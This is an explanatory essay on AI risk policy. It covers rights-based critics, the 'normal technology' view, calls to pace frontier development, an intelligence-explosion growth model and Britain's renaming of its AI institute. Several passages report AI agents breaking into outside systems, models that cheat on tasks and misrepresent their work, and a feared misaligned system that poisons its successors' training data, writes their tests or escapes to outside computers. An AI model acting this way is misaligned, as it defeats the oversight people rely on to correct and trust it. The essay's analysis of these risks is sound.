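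Müller and Spielkamp argue that a policy aimed at preventing extinction only seems politically neutral because nearly everyone shares the aim. In their view, a calculation that adds up lives leaves little room for rights. Suppose a welfare office cuts off a woman's benefits because of an algorithm's error and gives her no way to appeal. In an expected-value calculation, the wrong done to her is negligible beside a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. If rights limit what a government may do to a person, however much others gain, the office has wronged her and must put it right. Müller and Spielkamp object to a method that lets concern for future people override all other concerns, not to the concern itself.

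They suspect that the method also favours dangers that are easy to model. As a counterexample, they describe a chain in which human-rights violations weaken democracies, the weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with existential threats. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one caused by misaligned AI. They give no estimate for either and acknowledge that the suspected bias needs empirical study.

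AlgorithmWatch instead proposes assessing how AI affects people's fundamental rights, with the participation of those affected, and investigating systems already in use. Before regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, for example, it found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation did not effectively recognise regional candidates. A developer can correct this kind of fault, and a regulator can check the correction. The same approach would reveal less about whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon.

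### Who benefits from the warnings

Müller and Spielkamp think long-term risks are convenient for AI companies, which can show concern by funding safety research while avoiding responsibility for present harms. They argue that these risks cost the companies nothing in the near term, because profits will continue if AI stays controllable and won't matter if it doesn't. They also describe how people worried about existential risk gained access to legislators. In 2022, a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, placed Max Katz with US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that Open Philanthropy had a contact in an important office, but not that Katz changed Heinrich's mind.

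Some AI safety advocates agree with part of this criticism. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which calls for a broader coalition, concedes that the field excluded the public by design and for years held its discussions among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, describes the people he meets at conferences on AI risk as well-meaning experts, but he thinks their vocabulary lets policymakers ask how to stop AGI from controlling society without asking how AI companies might do so. He also thinks talk of scheming machines makes unreliable products sound powerful, so institutions may trust them with decisions they handle badly. He would rather discuss the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design outpaced its safety and whose failings changed how manufacturers built cars.

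Salvaggio wrote this in October 2025, and his view of AI as "hopelessly stupid" has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July. His warning about misplaced trust holds up better, because a system can be good at hacking but bad at deciding who should receive a benefit. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, complains that journalists treat people who build AI as the authorities on its dangers. Engineers know a good deal about how their models behave, but they have no special knowledge of how armies, hospitals or legislatures would respond.

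During a dispute about cybersecurity in August 2026, the American watchdog Public Citizen raised the question of who benefits. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, had published an open letter about cyberattacks carried out by AI. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, the companies saw a "limited window" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and internet infrastructure. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI, authorised testing and practical help from trusted providers.

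JB Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI policy, replied that the plan would enrich the industry without giving the public any safeguards over AI development. If the threat justified urgent government action, he said, it also justified binding rules, independent oversight and accountability for the companies that had created it.

The letter was about cyberattacks rather than extinction. Branch complained that companies had helped create a danger, fought regulation and then asked the public to pay for protection. Mint's opinion article *Futile to resist?* voices a similar suspicion about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to it, along with $4 million in cash for open-source security groups. Unlike cash, credits may turn their recipients into regular customers. Even so, a water company needs protection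 whoever created the danger, and new rules for American developers would not stop criminals from using open-weight models they have already downloaded. Branch's complaint is a good reason for governments to attach conditions to public money for cyber defence, but a weaker reason to withhold it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform society over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference.

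Most systems for predicting crime, insurance risks or child maltreatment still use decades-old statistical techniques, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, partly because complex models are harder to understand and so raise safety concerns. Rights groups have opposed these simpler systems for years, which supports the argument that an algorithm does not have to be advanced to do serious harm.

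If AI is normal technology, policies meant to contain superintelligence could make matters worse. Suppose a government allowed only three licensed companies to run powerful models. The restriction might prevent a disaster if superintelligence were close, but otherwise it would create a cartel, and a flaw in one company's model could affect a third of the country's hospitals at once. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to work on reducing uncertainty and to rely mainly on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, for protection against catastrophe.

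Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in October 2026, in an essay for their newsletter, Normal Tech. The previous month, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts. Narayanan and Kapoor believe such warnings are sincere but wrong, and that they hinder efforts to make AI safe. Most people, they observed, seemed to think the warnings were either true or a trick.

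Narayanan and Kapoor begin by agreeing with the safety movement that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, before COVID-19, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think the underlying problem is that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one.

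In their view, AI amplifies dangers like these. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, it increases an existing risk, and outbreak monitoring and vaccines help people whether or not AI played a part. Alignment does not solve this problem, because a model that does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar position, based on its authors' experience of debates about environmental catastrophe. They claim no expertise in AI, but they have found that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and require less sweeping remedies.

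Narayanan and Kapoor consider the world even less prepared for a cyber catastrophe than for a pandemic. Security professionals have kept losses from everyday attacks manageable, but they have no tradition of modelling catastrophic failures. Markets do not make up for this, because a company has little reason to prevent losses that fall on others. If a software supplier had a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost it $10 million and its customers $1 billion, it would have reason to spend up to $100,000 a year on prevention. Counting its customers' losses would raise that figure to about $10 million. Insurance does not solve the problem either. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has warned that losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and by 2022 it did not cover severe state-backed attacks.

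About five years ago, Narayanan was teaching Princeton undergraduates that a chain of failures could bring down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore take seriously a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that swarms of agents might take over the internet. They find his wording somewhat exaggerated, but they criticise the security profession for not studying the possibility.

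Other damage builds up slowly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh introduced the term **accumulative risk** for the gradual erosion of society's resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate it with chatbots, whose users click through to news sites much less often than users of ordinary search engines. This speeds up the decline of journalism. A town without reporters may take longer to find out that its water is contaminated or its officials are corrupt, so its next crisis does more damage. Price and Connelly's 2023 point about device addiction fits the same pattern. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people forget about pandemics because they are rare, but get used to institutional decay because it is common and gradual.

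Resilience cannot help after extinction, because nobody would be left to recover. Whether a government can rely on it therefore depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is, which is the question in dispute. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged several of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. The group denies that advanced AI would spread slowly and that controlling it without aligning it would be enough. It also rejects labelling some risks "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

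Slow adoption also offers no protection against an agent that escapes during testing, before anyone has adopted it. In September 2026, in Normal Tech's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still see the break-ins of 2026 mainly as a security problem, but they now say that controlling increasingly capable agents is unsolved and needs urgent investment. That brings them closer to the safety researchers than they were in 2025.

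They also think events have confirmed their prediction that AI would reveal dangerous behaviour before it could do serious damage. The agents that broke into outside systems were bad at hiding their traces and caused relatively little harm. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because investigators can count only the agents they have caught.

### Where the critics disagree

Müller and Spielkamp distrust the calculations of effective altruists, although they are willing to borrow quantitative methods that leave room for rights and justice. Narayanan and Kapoor call the same calculations "highly effective" at exposing poor preparation for pandemics. They accept their use for biological risks and object only to extending them to the far future or to extinction by AI. They also credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness, while AlgorithmWatch mostly describes the movement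 as a source of money and influence behind the wrong priorities.

These differences would affect a government's budget. A government that followed AlgorithmWatch would pay for rights assessments and for investigations of discrimination, data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. One that followed Narayanan and Kapoor would spend more on pandemic preparedness, cyber defence, protection against military AI and research into controlling agents. Much of the second list would also appeal to people who fear extinction, and it includes the kind of spending that the companies' August letter requested and Branch distrusted. Like Branch, however, Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies held responsible, in their case by making the companies liable for what their agents do.

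The critics also disagree about their opponents' conduct. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, saw what appeared to be a coordinated effort to publicise Coxon's resignation. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the safety community's response was unanimous enough to look coordinated, but doubted that it was. They attributed the response to people who had been eager for a newsworthy event after the agent break-ins had attracted far less attention.

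### The reply from those accused

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three versions of the charge that the warnings serve a corporate plan, and he considers all three clearly false. They claim that companies want to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get rules under which only a few large companies may operate.

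Alexander's main evidence is that many people with no company to promote share the fear. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is the better example, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

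Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry.

The warnings also seem to be poor marketing. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that politicians have responded by calling for hearings and pauses, which could slow data centre construction and hurt AI companies' plans to go public. This weakens Müller and Spielkamp's argument that long-term risks cost companies nothing in the near term. People who speak out can gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups, but that does not make them wrong.

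All this is good evidence that most of the people giving the warnings believe them. It rebuts the accusation of a hoax, but Salvaggio, Narayanan and Kapoor never made that accusation. It does not rebut the charge of false precision, because a survey of 1,580 researchers is still a collection of personal judgements.

Companies can also benefit from rules that their executives sincerely support. If a licence cost $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue could easily afford it, while a small competitor might have to close. Legislators therefore have to examine who gains from each proposal, even when its supporters are sincere. If executives sincerely think their products might kill everyone but keep building them, the public has more reason to want someone outside the companies to check their decisions.

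## The case for acting on catastrophic risk before it is demonstrated

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience. People who prioritize catastrophic risk reply that recovery from some disasters is impossible, and that governments may have only a few years to prevent them. In 2026 they increasingly based this argument on the use of AI to do AI research. If AI speeds up its own development enough, they argue, companies could soon have systems that nobody has tested properly or can correct.

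### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that people might lose control of AI systems capable of **recursive self-improvement**, meaning systems that can fully build their own successors. The company believes the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Quartz, 2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who helped write the essay, told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

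On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatories at its release (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress across the industry, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

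The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, reproduces its text and the signatories' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior people feared, but not of what most employees thought.

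The signatories turned to government because of competition between laboratories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this competition to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and barely delays the arrival of the most advanced systems. If its rivals slow down, a laboratory gains by continuing at the same pace. Every laboratory might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but none has a reason to slow down first.

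In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the break-in at Hugging Face had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

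Amodei would let companies keep training models, but he wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He proposed that companies give these evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

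Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments respond. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a possible public share offering. Amodei himself writes that coordination would let developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Limiting the pace of development in a way that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leaders.

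### From automated research to errors nobody can correct

The idea that machines might improve themselves is much older than these companies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an **intelligence explosion**, in which each new machine could design a still better one.

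*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent account. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of building and manufacturing.

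Automation would first enlarge the research workforce. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that a person would be given a working day to complete. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies now have thousands of people doing this work. The calculation assumes that future systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's. These automated researchers would then produce better and cheaper systems, and each improvement would enlarge the workforce again.

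Testing might not keep up with the development of new models. Suppose evaluators need three months to examine a model thoroughly. If a company develops one new model a year, they can finish long before the next arrives. If it develops one a month, they will be reporting on a model three generations old. Some other protections depend on physical work that AI can do little to speed up. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one. They expect attackers and defenders to be more evenly matched in cybersecurity, where both can work at the speed of software.

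Fast progress could lead to a loss of control because, as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to find faults and may lose the expertise to repair them. A company could use one AI system to check another, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem. They fear that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. For example, it might write training data that passes its faults on to the next model, and then help write the tests for that model. Engineers who discovered this several generations later might have no trustworthy system to go back to. A more capable system might also escape to outside computers and keep running there.

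Chan and colleagues also fear an intelligence explosion in which people keep control of AI. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival might attack first to prevent it. A government that had automated enough of its functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. Digital-rights groups have a similar concern about officials with powerful tools and little oversight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an earlier paper from the research organisation Forethought, similarly treats AI takeover as only one of several major challenges that would follow if AI compressed decades of research into years or months.

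### The evidence on speed

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. In one experiment, AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts. In another, an automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

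The companies supply most of these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work behind the 26%. More code also does not mean a proportional increase in research. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, yet the company has found no sustained doubling of its research speed. For example, if a project takes 16 hours, half of them spent writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes nine hours. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

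Chan and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and still need people to step in. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

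Whether the feedback loop would accelerate depends largely on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists model this with an equation in which research labour drives progress and past progress makes further progress harder. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder improvement becomes as *A* rises. If AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

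Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The first row of the table uses their figures. The other two rows keep the same β and first doubling time but use invented values of λ.

| λ | *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
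| 1.40 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | about 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | about 3.4 years |
| 0.62 | 0.61 | 4.5 months | 5.9 months | about 12.5 years |

In the first row, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, so a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks. In the last row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The data cannot rule out such a slowdown. The 90% intervals for *r* in the three areas are 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21, so two of the three include values below 1.

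The central estimate may also be too high. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6, which is surprising if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew quickly during the years the data cover, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the estimates may count gains from larger computers as the work of researchers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*.

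Even if *r* is above 1, other constraints could slow the loop. Large experiments need computing power, and it is unclear how far small experiments can replace them. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can learn mathematics and coding from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers, but biology may still depend on slow laboratory work. A large training run can take three months or more. Ord considers it crucial how long each round of improvement takes. He finds that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round rapidly approaches zero. This makes the most extreme outcome less likely than some recent economic models suggest, but Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never reaches infinity in a finite time, which a government might also struggle to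 cope with.

### How much evidence a government should need

People on both sides of the "evidence dilemma" worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, including Bengio and Hinton on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other. Agreement about the evidence would not settle what a government should do, because that also depends on how bad it would be to act too soon or wait too long.

Governments can still reduce online fraud with a late law, but a law may be useless once people have lost control of an AI system. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is one person's judgement, but it carries more weight than a warning from someone who had always expected disaster, because Christiano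 had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would speed up medical research as much as he expects, a slowdown of a year or two would lead to deaths. Irreversibility alone therefore does not settle the question, but it supports doing more to avoid a disaster from which nobody could recover than to avoid even a painful delay.

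Another reason to start early is that institutions need time. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. In the four years before he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. A regulator needs a law, a budget, trained staff and access to companies before it can inspect anything. If this took three years and a dangerous acceleration became obvious only six months before it got out of control, a government that waited for clear signs would be two and a half years late. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's conclusion that companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work.

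EFF's demand for demonstrated risks is partly a defence against arguments of this kind. If someone claims that AI has just a 0.01% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Nobody can refute such a small probability, and an official could use it to defend secret inspections or a ban on open-weight models. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

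Early rules may also have the wrong target. Amodei, for example, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks. He compares learning about alignment from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now that researchers have capable models to examine. If he is right, the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter identified a real danger but asked for a pause at least three years too soon.

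A more basic problem with a speed limit is that a law needs to define what it limits, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has yet precisely defined an intelligence explosion. Companies might also satisfy only the wording of a rule. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a law could specify risk reports that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and keeps another that it takes more seriously.

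These objections are weaker against a duty to report how much research AI does, which is cheap, gives officials little power and is easy to repeal. Officials also need these reports because companies use new systems internally before anyone outside sees them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, but a government that acts only on finished models may miss research speeding up inside the company. Chan and colleagues would therefore require companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers, which would help determine the value of *r*.

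Some researchers had already argued for rules that produce evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warned that demanding too much proof before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks, and noted that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used such demands to delay regulation. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm. A limit is still needed under both arguments, because a simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions.

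Governments need better evidence to justify more intrusive powers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare such powers in advance and use them as evidence about the risks emerges. The proposals include options to pause particular research tasks at data centres and a requirement to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection. A summary of the paper by GovAI, the research centre where Chan works, adds a limit on how fast capabilities can grow. A legislature could adopt this approach and still limit officials' discretion by writing into law what they must show before using each power. It would then have to decide what counts as sufficient warning, which would revive much of the original disagreement in a more manageable form.

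### An example of expected loss

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on one of two programmes. All figures here are invented. Everyday cyberattacks cost the country $10 billion a year, and the first programme would reduce this loss by 5%, saving $500 million a year. The second would cut the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion by one hundredth, for example from 1% to 0.99%.

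The yearly saving from the second programme is the yearly probability of catastrophe multiplied by the cost of the catastrophe and the share of the risk that the programme removes. If the probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the programme saves $100 million, just enough to cover its cost. If the probability is 1%, the programme saves $1 billion, twice as much as the cybersecurity programme. The two programmes save the same amount if the probability is 0.5%.

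The probability is only one of the disputed numbers. The table shows the expected saving for different views of how well the programme works.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Programme removes 0.1% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | $100 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |

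Someone who thinks the risk is high may still reject the programme. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks catastrophe is very likely, but he calls human security measures futile once recursive self-improvement is properly under way. On his view, money spent on such measures belongs in the left-hand column or below it. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed, random probability of disaster and believes careful choices can make the risks very small, which supports the right-hand column.

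The effect also depends on other governments. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. A programme that restrained only American companies would reduce the risk less, and might increase it if less careful developers took the lead.

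Officials could assess the value of the first programme much more easily, because they can count losses from cyberattacks before and after they spend the money. After twenty years without a catastrophe, they still could not tell whether the yearly chance had been 1% or 0.99%. They would have to judge the second programme by indirect signs, such as whether evaluators find dangerous behaviour that companies had missed. The calculation also leaves out rights, an omission Müller and Spielkamp would object to.

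### How far the forecasts diverge

Expert estimates fall on both sides of the 0.5% yearly chance at which the two programmes are equal. Criticising the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. Soares did not specify a period, but if these figures cover the next ten years and the danger is the same each year, they correspond to the following yearly chances.

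| Chance over ten years | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 0.2% |
| 20% | about 2.2% |
| 90% | about 21% |

The cybersecurity programme in the example saves more at the lowest figure, and the catastrophe programme saves more at the others if it really removes a hundredth of the risk. Soares based his range on the opinions he takes seriously rather than on a survey, so it leaves out people who think the risk is negligible. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, researchers' estimates fell on both sides of 10%.

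Soares argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once. The comparison is persuasive on the burden of proof, because few people would accept a 2% chance of dying on their way to work. But engineers can inspect a bridge and compare it with thousands of others, and drivers can use another road while it is closed. No government can assess the risk from a future AI system in that way, or shut down the industry in every other country.

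Forecasts of timing also differ. Chan and colleagues report that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations use measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long human experts take to do the tasks that AI can complete. That time at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. If the best systems can now complete tasks that take an expert 16 hours, they need five more doublings to reach 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That would take 15 months at the recent rate and almost three years at the older one. METR's usual standard also requires success only half the time, which is too unreliable for work that nobody checks.

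An AI that can complete a long project can't necessarily run a laboratory without people, and one that could would not immediately transform the economy. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, says that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They partly disagree, but they are also forecasting different events, since AI could accelerate research inside a company long before hospitals and factories changed how they work.

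Some of these forecasts can soon be tested. Amodei's warning about a swarm that could take over the internet covers the period up to September 2027. If no such swarm appears by then, the danger may still have been real, because companies might have prevented it. Data on the companies' internal research spending could narrow the range for *r* sooner, and would show whether AI is speeding up research or only the writing of code.

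## How governments moved from AI safety to AI security

A government that wants to limit automated AI research, or just to check what companies report about it, needs people who can examine the most advanced models. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes for this work in November 2023. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. They still wanted the institutes to work on threats to national security but no longer on bias, a position that matched neither side's programme in the dispute over priorities.

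### Britain renames its institute

The British institute began with a wide remit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Rishi Sunak's government promised research on "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, narrowed the AI Safety Institute's remit on 14 February 2025. He told the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy, that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on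 bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle (2025) explained his reasons on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that over the previous 18 months AI had clearly become more capable in ways that mattered to national security. His own department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which was meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly.

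Kyle had also argued on principle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, that the institute's staff should not decide what counts as bias because they were scientists rather than politicians. But scientists can measure how often a model rejects loan applicants from one postcode, just as they can measure how often it helps someone build a weapon. How much of either to tolerate is a political question, so Kyle's argument does not justify studying only one of them.

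Kyle still counted losing control of AI as a risk. In the same speech he rejected "doomsayers" but said that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and that his scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In his letter he repeated a warning from the first *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. People worried about catastrophe therefore kept much of what they wanted from the institute, while those worried about unfair decisions could no longer expect their concern to be studied by what Kyle called the largest government team of its kind in the world.

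The government gave conflicting accounts of how much had changed. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described its priorities as the ones the team had always had. A spokesperson told the technology news site UKTN that bias and free speech had "never been priorities" for the institute. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 promise, which Kyle appears to have withdrawn, but it seems a fair description of the institute's practice. In May 2024 the institute reported tests of models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of their safeguards. None of the posts in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, from before or after the renaming, has bias or discrimination in its title.

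### Objections to the new remit

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute thought the promise was worth keeping. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. These harms had already happened, as had the $25 million deepfake theft that Kyle described in Munich, so the government's distinction between fraud and bias did not separate demonstrated harms from speculative ones.

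Birtwistle also asked whether anyone in government still planned to deal with such harms. According to Kyle's letter, the government would encourage companies to build fairer tools, but this is different from testing a model before its release, which the institute can do because developers give it access.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those choices to the most powerful internet platforms. He also argued that security and transparency do not compete, because public confidence depends on both.

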